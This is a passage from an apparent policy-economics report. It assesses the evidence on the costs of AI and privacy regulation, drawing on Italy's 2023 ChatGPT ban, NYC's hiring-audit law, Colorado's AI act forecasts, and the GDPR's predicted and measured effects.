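For a government considering a permanent ban on AI chatbots, the 6.4% is a valid estimate of lost software output only if Italian users obeyed the ban, GitHub activity measures economic value, the effect over four weeks resembles the effect over many years, and the ChatGPT of 2023 resembles the AI tools people use now.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italian search activity would have been without the ban. On the first working day, the index of Google searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than this estimate, and over the week it averaged 21 points higher. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's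 location, rose by about 9%.

Searches don't show how many people succeeded, and the answer makes a large difference. The measured fall in output is an average over developers who lost ChatGPT, those who evaded the block and those who had never used it:

measured fall = share who used ChatGPT × share of users cut off × fall per person cut off

The following shares are invented, but both rows are consistent with a measured fall of 6.4%.

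| Developers who used ChatGPT | Users cut off | Fall per person cut off | Total fall if nobody evaded the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 43% | 12.8% |
| 60% | 80% | 13% | 8.0% |

A government that expects as much evasion as in Italy could use the 6.4% figure directly, but one that plans stricter enforcement would need to know which row is more accurate. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists evasion and developers who never used ChatGPT among the limits of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study.

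Evasion can also exaggerate the harm from a ban at first, because setting up a VPN takes time away from work. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally attributed the brief drop in releases to this. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying only the first week, when they thought few people would have a VPN yet, and found similar effects. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day, so this check is weak. The best evidence that people complied comes from Bertomeu and colleagues, who used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban.

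Some users may have switched to other tools. GitHub Copilot, an AI program that completes code as the developer types, still worked in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. They conclude that few people switched. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but switching would also have made output fall less in the languages Copilot fully supported.

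**Economic value.** Both developer studies count activity on public projects, many of them run by volunteers, and miss the private code that most companies write. Coding activity can also change more than the amount of finished software. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang described earlier, releases rose a sixth as much as coding activity. If the same ratio held in Italy, a 6.4% fall in activity would mean about 1% fewer releases. Share prices are closer to economic value, but they leave out unlisted firms, workers and consumers.

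**Duration.** People who expect a ban to end soon may postpone some work. If Italian developers had done this, their output should have risen above its earlier level once ChatGPT returned, but Bonabi and colleagues saw no such rise in the following four weeks. Under a permanent ban, developers would have time to find other tools and improve their own skills, which would reduce the loss. But lost learning could add up over the years. Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although this result is only weakly significant.

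In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old, and developers typically copied its code from a chat window. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, estimates that coding activity rose as developers adopted later tools. The cumulative increase was 40% with code-completion tools, 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. A ban on all such tools would probably cost far more now than in 2023, but a ban on one product might cost less because users have more alternatives.

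Dependence on AI has also grown. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run experiments in which developers do some of their tasks without AI. It reports that significantly more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work that way. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which discouraged some people. The developers who refuse may be the ones who gain most from AI, so experiments with volunteers are likely to understate the losses from a ban, which would affect those developers too.

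Most AI rules restrict use far less than a ban does. If a rule led 6% of developers to give up AI tools, the same share as in the invented audit example, the Italian figure would imply a loss of about 0.4% of output.

### Outages as repeated small experiments

AI services also fail by accident, which gives researchers more events to study. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 complete ChatGPT outages that occurred during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compares trading by small investors during an outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also use ChatGPT outages to study how investors trade.

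Studying outages avoids some of the problems with studying the Italian ban. People can't use a VPN to get around an outage that affects every country, and a coincidence is less likely to distort an average over 21 outages than an estimate from one ban. But people have little time to adapt during an outage, so outages provide even less evidence than the ban about the effects of a permanent restriction. Trading is also a poor measure of output, and the models of 2023 and 2024 are already old.

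An outage of a current coding agent would be more informative. Researchers could compare developers who rely on that agent with those who use a competing one, to see whether the first group published fewer releases during the outage and caught up later. They would need records of which tool each developer uses, like the usage data Demirer, Musolff and Yang obtained.

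## What early laws in New York City and Colorado reveal

Italy's ban lasted four weeks, too short to show how employers behave under a permanent rule. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Colorado passed a much broader AI act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Nobody can now test a think tank's forecast that the state would lose up to 40,000 jobs under the original act.

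### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

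New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives interviews more weight than the software's score therefore needs no audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

### Why a missing notice does not prove a violation

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched each employer's website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked everything the students recorded.

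| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. But an employer with no visible audit or notice might not use such a tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it. It might email the notice to applicants, which the law allows, and the students would not have seen it because they did not apply for jobs. It might have posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them. Other explanations point to violations: the employer might not know about the law, might be using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or might be keeping its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider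 cannot tell these cases apart.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. This is lawful but has an opportunity cost, and outside observers can't distinguish it from ignoring the law.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a low impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The published results probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

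A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits but did not solve the problem. By November 2024, they had collected 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Such software often includes AI, but the law does not cover all of it.

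In the study by Wright and colleagues, 14 of 267 employers with New York vacancies, or about 5%, published an audit. That share is therefore not a compliance rate, which would divide the number of employers that comply by the number that the law covers. Nobody knows the second number, so the table shows the compliance rate under four assumptions about it.

| Share of employers with a covered tool | Compliance rate |
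|---|---|
| 5.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even these rates are based on the assumption that only covered employers publish audits, but at least one employer published an audit and stated that its tool was not covered.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

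*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the department took the 32 companies in the review from researchers' lists of firms that had published audits. The 17 problems therefore show how well some employers comply when they try, not how many ignore the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had relied mainly on complaints, and most complaints may never have reached it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and refused to look for violations that nobody had reported.

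Weak enforcement lowers the fine an employer can expect to pay. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year. If complying costs a hypothetical $20,000, an employer that considers only the fine would save money on average by ignoring the law if its chance of paying the full $547,500 is below about 3.7%.

Stricter enforcement could now reveal more about compliance. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a commissioner with a more aggressive approach. The number of published audits should rise sharply if many employers had been ignoring the law, but change little if most were right that it did not cover them, although some cautious employers may publish audits they do not need.

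### How the compliance rate changes a forecast

Suppose a city expects 2,000 employers to use hiring tools that a new audit law is meant to cover. Each employer that complies spends $20,000 a year, and each audit prevents five unfair rejections, which the city values at $5,000 each. An employer that decides the law does not cover it spends $1,000 on legal advice. The city spends $2 million a year on enforcement in every case. These figures are invented, and the table is in millions of dollars a year.

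| Compliance rate | Employers' costs | City's cost | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.0 | 2.0 | 50.0 | +8.0 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 | +2.0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −3.4 |

If the city assumes full compliance and the true rate is 5%, it overstates the total cost by a factor of seven and the benefit by a factor of 20. The net benefit turns negative because enforcement and legal advice cost money even when few employers carry out an audit.

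The benefit could be even smaller if the employers that comply are those whose tools are already fair, since they risk the least by publishing an audit. Each audit might then prevent one unfair rejection instead of five, and the benefit at 5% compliance would be $0.5 million.

The EU's support study for the AI Act did not account for firms that ignore or avoid the law. The UK's assessment did, but it had no evidence for the shares of businesses it assumed would act. Employers can avoid California's ADMT rules in a similar way, because the rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

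### What a think tank forecast for Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and similar matters. Companies using these systems had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year and let people appeal decisions. Developers had to document their systems' uses and limitations.

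The Colorado General Assembly (2024) published a fiscal note on how the bill would affect the state's own budget, but could not estimate even the revenue from fines. The most quoted economic forecast came later, in *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report by the Common Sense Institute. This think tank calls itself non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise".

The report names no sponsor. Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, a funding profile based on tax filings, lists $4.7 million in grants to the institute between 2020 and 2025, including $1.4 million from the Adolph Coors Foundation. The Colorado Times Recorder (2026), a news site critical of the institute, says that Coors and Anschutz, both prominent in the state's Republican politics, have funded the institute since its early days. These grants supported the institute in general and are not evidence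 that anyone paid for this forecast.

Young and colleagues used a commercial model from the company REMI that traces how a change in costs or investment spreads through a regional economy. They ran it with several different assumptions.

| Assumption | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital is 17% lower | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital is 39.6% lower | 764 | $143 million |
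| The technology sector adds about 40% less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Spending on human resources (HR) technology is 10% higher | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs in six industries are 1% higher | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

The first two rows rely on a study of venture capital in Europe after the GDPR took effect. For 2026, Young and colleagues started with expected GDP growth of $28 billion and assumed $10,426 of venture capital for every $1 million of that growth, which gives $292 million. A 17% cut removes about $50 million.

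For the third row, they applied the fall of about 40% in money raised per deal to the technology sector's whole contribution to growth, which multiplies the job losses by 40. But the European study measured funding for young companies, and an established software firm can keep growing without venture capital.

The 10% in the HR estimate comes from the exposure research by Eloundou and colleagues, where it is a minimum share of a worker's tasks that AI could affect. It is unrelated to the cost of obeying a law.

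The largest estimate depends on the 1% rise in costs, which Young and colleagues describe as highly conservative and chose partly because little data existed. In their HR scenario, $99 million of extra cost leads to 1,480 lost jobs. At the same ratio, a loss of 40,000 jobs would require about $2.7 billion of extra cost a year. California, a much larger state, expected its 2024 draft of the ADMT rules to cost businesses $835 million in the first year. The two laws differ, but the comparison does not support calling 1% conservative.

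The forecast also leaves out any benefit from reducing discrimination, which was the purpose of the act. It is best read as a set of "what if" calculations, since the projected job losses range from 328 to 40,000 depending on the assumption used.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, then scaled the forecast up, estimating that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs, or 713,000 if productivity fell by 1% (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). The Chamber attributes the 1% fall to a projection by the Common Sense Institute. But the institute had only taken an assumption that a Florida think tank made for Florida and calculated what it would mean for Colorado.

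### A law that changed before it applied

The act was originally due to start on 1 February 2026. *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) recommended a one-year delay if lawmakers could not fix the act's problems in time. Lawmakers shelved the bill meant to fix them. In August 2025, business, consumer and labour groups failed to agree on a compromise. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) blamed demands for a stricter liability system. Lawmakers instead moved the start to 30 June 2026.

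In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the new law covers technology that materially influences a decision about a person, even if a human makes the final choice. Companies must tell people that they are using it, and explain its role when a decision goes against someone. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from internal risk programmes to notices and human review.

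The details of Colorado's law were still unsettled in late October 2026, when the state held a hearing on draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the state had published no numerical estimate of the rules' cost to businesses. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer advocates in asking for stronger rules. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) discusses a proposed policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission says federal law may override the state's.

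The forecast of 40,000 lost jobs was conditional on the 2024 act taking effect. Since it never did, employment in Colorado in 2030 cannot show whether the forecast was right, and a forecast of 400 or 400,000 would be just as untestable. People can also still cite the forecast in later debates. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in the Colorado Sun, repeated the figures of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs a few weeks after the repeal.

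The act may still have had effects, because firms plan before a law comes into force. The same article cites a report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation that companies reconsidered investing in the state. Both sources campaign for lighter regulation, and companies that oppose a law have a reason to blame it for decisions they would have made anyway.

Early reactions also complicate any study of the new law. Suppose AI firms in Colorado created 50 jobs per 10,000 workers in 2023, 46 in 2026 and 45 in 2027, while those in neighbouring states created 50 every year (the numbers are invented). Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −1 job per 10,000 workers if the comparison starts in 2026, and −5 if it starts in 2023. The earlier start captures firms' reactions to the 2024 act, but also everything else that happened in Colorado over the four years.

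The repeal offers a better check on whether the 2024 act deterred investment. If it did, investment in Colorado should have risen relative to similar states after May 2026, though the recovery might be partial because a new law was on its way.

### Places that legislate first are different

New York City and Colorado are unusual places to study AI rules because both have large technology sectors. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the city a leading hub for AI, with more than 2,000 startups. In Colorado, the technology sector produces about 20% of GDP. A state with few AI developers would have less investment to lose by copying Colorado's law, but its residents might face just as many automated decisions.

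Many employers will put up with an audit because they need to be in New York City, but employers in a smaller city might move to the suburbs to avoid one. If a technology slump hit one place harder just as the law took effect, it would also distort a comparison between the two.

Politics also affects which laws researchers can study. Colorado's demanding act drew so much opposition that lawmakers replaced it before its requirements took effect, while New York City's law survived with a definition that lets many employers avoid it. If this pattern is common, researchers will mostly measure the effects of mild or weakly enforced laws, and their results will understate what a strict law would do.

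### When firms follow one city's rules everywhere

Crenshaw and Richards argue that companies operating nationwide are in effect bound by the strictest state's rules. If so, a law in one place also changes what happens in the places that researchers use for comparison. The estimated effect of a hiring audit law is then

effect of an audit × (share of employers audited in the city − share audited elsewhere)

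In the study by Wright and colleagues, about 5.2% of employers with New York vacancies had published an audit, compared with 3.2% of employers without New York vacancies. If an audit narrowed the gap in selection rates between men and women by 10 percentage points at each employer that had one, the average gap would differ between the two groups by roughly 10 × (5.2% − 3.2%) = 0.2 points. A researcher could easily miss such a small difference and conclude that audits do not work.

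The 3.2% represents only four employers, and some of them may have had New York offices that were not hiring that month. The company that switched off its tools only for New York jobs did the opposite of what Crenshaw and Richards describe. Firms probably treat jurisdictions differently when it is easy to do so, such as when a recruiter can simply not use a tool. A vendor that improves its software after an audit is more likely to send the update to every customer. Applicants in other cities would then benefit too, but New York's assessment would not include them, and a comparison between cities would not show the gain.

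Colorado's new law and California's ADMT rules both take effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers should not use either state as an unregulated comparison for the other. Small employers may be an exception, because California's rules exempt many of them while Colorado's law sets no minimum employer size. Researchers could compare small employers that use hiring software in the two states, as long as vendors do not build Colorado's notices into the products they sell in California.

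## The GDPR's forecast and its measured outcome

Nobody could test the forecasts for Colorado's 2024 act, because the state repealed it first. Forecasts for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how organisations collect, use and store personal data, can be tested, because the law has applied since May 2018 and researchers have measured many of its effects. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) predicted that the law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it instead raised firms' production costs by €18.1 billion a year. The two figures cover different firms and different kinds of cost, but the predicted saving would offset only about an eighth of the estimated cost.

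### Where the €2.3 billion came from

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each EU country had turned into its own national law, so a firm with branches in several countries had to follow several versions. The Commission used the standard cost model to estimate what this duplication cost.

The Commission assumed that a firm needed ten hours of legal advice (€2,500), translations (€2,000) and ten hours of office work (€500) for each extra country. Firms would repeat the work every five years, so each extra country cost €1,000 a year. To estimate how many firms this affected, the Commission treated 42% of the 21 million EU businesses as subject to the old directive in practice. It assumed that 21% of those traded with other EU countries and that half of these traders had a branch or agent there. Its total implies the following calculation.

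| Firms with a branch or agent in | Number of firms | Extra countries counted | Yearly cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other EU country | 88,217 | 1 | 88 |
| Two or three | 264,649 | 2 | 529 |
| Four or more | 573,407 | 4 | 2,294 |
| Total | about 926,000 | | 2,911 |

Nearly 80% of the cost comes from the "four or more" row, which contains implausibly many firms. The EU had only about 40,000 firms with more than 250 employees. If only those firms had branches in four other countries, the row's cost would fall to €160 million. The 21% came from surveys of companies selling to consumers, but the Commission applied it to every kind of business. In its own survey of 383 small and medium-sized firms, 5% reported difficulties in transferring data to another EU country.

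A uniform law also doesn't remove the need for translation. A French shop with German customers still has to explain in German how it uses their data. Translation makes up 40% of the assumed cost per country, so up to €1.2 billion of the yearly saving was unlikely from the start.

The Commission's annex on costs gives a net saving of €1.56 billion a year, not €2.3 billion. The items below, some recalculated from the annex's assumptions, reproduce the lower figure.

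| Change | Effect (€ million) |
|---|---|
| One law instead of many | +2,911 |
| No general duty to notify authorities of data processing | +130 |
| Clearer information for the public (one-off) | −882 |
| Documents demonstrating compliance | −582 |
| Reports of data breaches | −20 |
| Net saving | 1,557 |

The annex seems to charge the whole one-off cost to a single year. Spreading it over five years gives a net saving of €2.26 billion, which is probably how officials reached the headline figure.

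### Costs the Commission left out

The €2.3 billion covers only the cost of providing information to authorities and the public. It excludes what firms spend on changing how they store, protect or use data, although the Commission estimated some of that spending separately. The Commission expected that 90% of large firms would already have someone doing the work of a data protection officer. The other 4,000 would each hire one for €80,000 a year, at a total cost of €320 million.

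Firms would also have to write an impact assessment for risky uses of data, at a cost of €14,000 for a small one and €149,000 for a large one. The Commission didn't estimate how many firms would need one, so it had no estimate of the total cost. If firms wrote 100,000 small assessments a year, the total would be €1.4 billion a year.

The Commission rated the law's effects on costs, innovation and international competitiveness as "positive", but gave no figure for innovation or competitiveness. It expected consumers to trust online services more and firms to develop new privacy tools. It acknowledged that the rules might discourage some foreign companies from doing business in the EU, but did not estimate the loss to their customers.

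Critics raised these problems at the time. According to Hansard's *Data Protection* (2012), the UK government disputed the €2.3 billion figure that November. The Ministry of Justice complained that the Commission had not properly quantified compliance costs and might have overstated the benefits of a single law, as Out-Law reported in *Data protection reforms underestimate costs for business, says Government*. The European Parliament's *Data Protection Review* (2012) examined the proposal's effects on innovation, including the use of big data and cloud computing. SIRA Consulting estimated the burden on Dutch businesses, including both compliance costs and paperwork.

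### Firms stored less data

Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to measure how much data firms stored and how much computing they did between 2015 and 2021. They compared firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

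To infer a cost from these changes, the researchers estimated how easily firms replace data with computing. The elasticity of substitution was only 0.32 to 0.44, which means firms cannot easily replace one with the other. A firm that cut its data much more than its computing must therefore have faced a large rise in the cost of data. The average rise was 22%, and it was smaller for larger firms.

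The effect on total costs was much smaller, because data account for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, and that spending is a small part of their costs. Variable production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing. The €18.1 billion is the total for all EU firms in these industries.

This estimate is more credible than the surveys in which firms reported their own compliance costs. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the average cost at anywhere from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. If each of the 8.8 million firms in the Commission's calculation had spent $1.7 million, the total would have been about $15 trillion, close to the EU's yearly GDP. The surveys must have covered firms with far higher costs than most.

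The €18.1 billion estimate also has limits. The study left out multinational companies, which had the most to gain from a uniform law. If the €2.9 billion saving on duplication was real, it would have gone mainly to them, and subtracting it would still leave a net cost of about €15 billion. The researchers used one provider's customers to represent whole industries, although they found similar results for start-ups and for firms that use only one cloud provider. They did not estimate fixed costs, lost innovation or the value of better privacy.

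### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier.

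The apps that left had a combined market share of about 3%. The larger loss in the study comes from apps that developers never launched. New apps per quarter fell by 47% after May 2018, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Developers would have dropped only the weak apps if they could tell in advance which ones would succeed. The researchers conclude that success is hard to predict, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also removes nearly half of the successful ones.

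How much users lose depends on how easily one app replaces another. If the missing apps are a random selection, and most people choose no new app in a given quarter, the demand model in the study implies roughly

remaining value = (remaining share of apps)¹⁻ˢ

where *s* is 0 if every app offers something different and 1 if all apps are perfect substitutes. With 53% of apps remaining and the estimated *s* of 0.36, users keep about 66% of the value. That is close to the study's own result, a long-run loss of 32%. If *s* were 0.9, the loss would be only about 6%.

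**Was the GDPR responsible?** Kollnig and Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), argue that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was already removing apps that lacked a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar drop in its app count that spring.

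Janßen and colleagues considered whether Google's privacy policies explained the exits and concluded that the timing did not fit. They also found that 30% of apps requesting sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 16% of other apps, but a purge of apps without privacy policies would produce the same pattern. Developers' locations do not help separate the two causes either. In the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, while the share for six distant countries, including Japan and India, ranged from 38% to 50%. The GDPR applies to any app with EU users, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

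The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches fell by about half in Apple's store too, where Google's purge cannot explain the drop. But the decline began before the GDPR took effect, and new apps on Google's store kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter in late 2018 to 60,000 in 2020. An already maturing market might explain part of the decline.

A survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore deterred some products, but the 47% is better read as an upper estimate of its effect on new apps.

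### Venture capital and web technology

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States. This early version found 17.6% fewer deals in the EU and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. A later DCI press release put the falls at 26.1% and 33.8%.

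The first two percentages would halve total investment if they applied to every deal alike:

(1 − 0.176) × (1 − 0.396) = 0.50

Yet MediaPost also quotes a fall of $3.38 million, or only 15%, from an average of $23.18 million raised per week in each country and type of technology. The two percentages probably differ because the one for deal size gives small deals as much weight as large ones, while a few large deals dominate the total. The difference matters because the think tank that forecast job losses in Colorado applied the fall of about 40% to the technology sector's whole contribution to growth.

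The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, confirms the decline and finds it strongest for newer firms, firms that rely on data and firms that sell to consumers. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the data end less than a year after the GDPR took effect, so they cannot show whether investment recovered.

The comparison with the United States may also exaggerate the loss if deals moved there from the EU. Suppose each side has 100 deals, and ten then move from the EU to the United States. The EU has lost ten deals, but difference-in-differences gives (90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors made fewer EU deals after May 2018 and moved towards ventures closer to home. They also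 relied more on joint investments, especially with EU-based lead investors, which offset part of the decline.

Most websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised concentration in the vendor market by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share.

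By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but the rise in concentration persisted among advertising vendors. A study of the whole market would have reported a large effect if it stopped measuring in June 2018, and almost none if it looked only at December.

### Evidence of benefits

New apps became less intrusive. The share requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the GDPR to 44% afterwards. After allowing for an earlier downward trend, Janßen and colleagues attribute about two percentage points of the fall to the period after the law took effect.

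The GDPR did not harm all digital businesses, and some advertisers benefited. Demirer and colleagues cite research showing that people who still agreed to tracking became more valuable to advertisers, and other research showing that targeting improved. They also cite a study that found no short-run effect on agreements between internet networks to exchange traffic.

*Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook* (Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel, 2025) credits the GDPR with reducing legal uncertainty and increasing trust, but does not quantify either effect. The report, written for the think tank CERRE with support from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, is otherwise critical of the 2012 assessment.

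None of these studies put a monetary value on privacy. For the GDPR to break even, its privacy benefits would have to be worth €18.1 billion a year, or about €40 for each of about 450 million people. Many people might consider that a fair price for more control over their data, but the calculation leaves out any apps and services that developers abandoned.

### Which predictions were right

| Subject | Prediction in 2012 | Later evidence | Verdict |
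|---|---|---|---|
| One law for the EU | Saves €2.9 billion a year | Fewer legal differences, but uneven enforcement | Right direction, size probably too large |
| Data protection officers | 4,000 new posts in large firms | About 500,000 organisations had registered one by 2019 | Far too low |
| Firms' costs | €2.3 billion lower, paperwork only | €18.1 billion higher production costs | Probably wrong in sign |
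| Competition | A more level playing field | Higher concentration among web vendors, mostly temporary | Wrong in sign at first |
| Innovation | Positive | Fewer venture deals and new apps | Wrong in sign in the short run |
| Data storage | No estimate | 26% lower | Never considered |
| Privacy | Better, with no estimate | Slightly less intrusive new apps | Right direction |

Bassini and colleagues take the figure of 500,000 from a study by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The figure needs some caution because it includes public bodies and organisations that had an officer before the GDPR, and because many officers work part-time. The final law also dropped the draft's exemption for most firms with fewer than 250 employees. Even so, an average extra cost of €4,600 a year for each organisation would cancel the predicted saving of €2.3 billion.

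Lawmakers negotiated over the draft for four years after the Commission published its assessment, so some of the assessment's errors reflect changes to the text. But later amendments don't explain the Commission's choice to leave compliance costs out of its headline saving.

### Do governments usually underestimate costs?

The GDPR is unusual in this respect. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly from US regulators of pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was more than 25% above the later estimate for 14 rules and more than 25% below it for only three.

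Much of the error came from misjudging how much firms would do rather than the cost per unit. For the environmental and workplace rules, forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. But firms often removed fewer tonnes than expected, because regulators had misjudged the baseline or some firms did not comply. In those cases the forecast benefits were probably too high as well, as in the invented New York example where few employers carry out an audit. For rules that used taxes or tradable permits, forecasts of the cost per tonne were consistently too high, partly because firms invented cheaper methods.

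Newer reviews offer broad but more tentative support for this. The US Office of Management and Budget (2005) examined 47 federal rules in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* and found that agencies overestimated benefits more often than costs. Harrington (2006) studied a larger set in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* and found no clear bias in the ratio of benefits to costs. Kopits and colleagues (2014), economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reviewed five of the agency's rules. Several seemed to have cost less than forecast, but the data were too limited for a general conclusion. None of these samples is random, because researchers can study only rules that left usable records.

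These rules differ from the GDPR partly in which costs officials tried to estimate. An environmental regulator estimates the cost of a filter that a factory has to install. The Commission estimated the cost of forms and notices, but the GDPR also required firms to take "appropriate" security measures, which they had to define for themselves.

### Why cheap compliance can hide an expensive rule

The retrospective studies compare direct costs, meaning what firms spend to comply, so they leave out firms that respond to a rule by abandoning a product.

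Suppose a government expects 1,000 developers of free apps to spend €10,000 each to comply with a new privacy rule, or €10 million in total. After the rule takes effect, 600 comply and 400 withdraw their apps or never launch them. A researcher who surveys spending finds that developers spent €6 million and concludes that the forecast was two-thirds too high.

The 400 missing apps add further losses. Each would have earned its developer less than €10,000, since the developer would otherwise have paid to comply. At an average of €5,000, the lost profit is €2 million. But developers consider their own profit and ignore most of what a free app is worth to its users. If each app was worth €50,000 more to users than the alternatives they now choose, users lose €20 million. The rule then costs €28 million in total, nearly three times the forecast that seemed too high.

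Users might also lose almost nothing if the 400 missing apps were copies of other apps, and they might gain if those apps would have secretly sold their locations. To judge the rule, a government needs to know what the missing products would have done, but products that never appeared have no sales figures or customer reviews.

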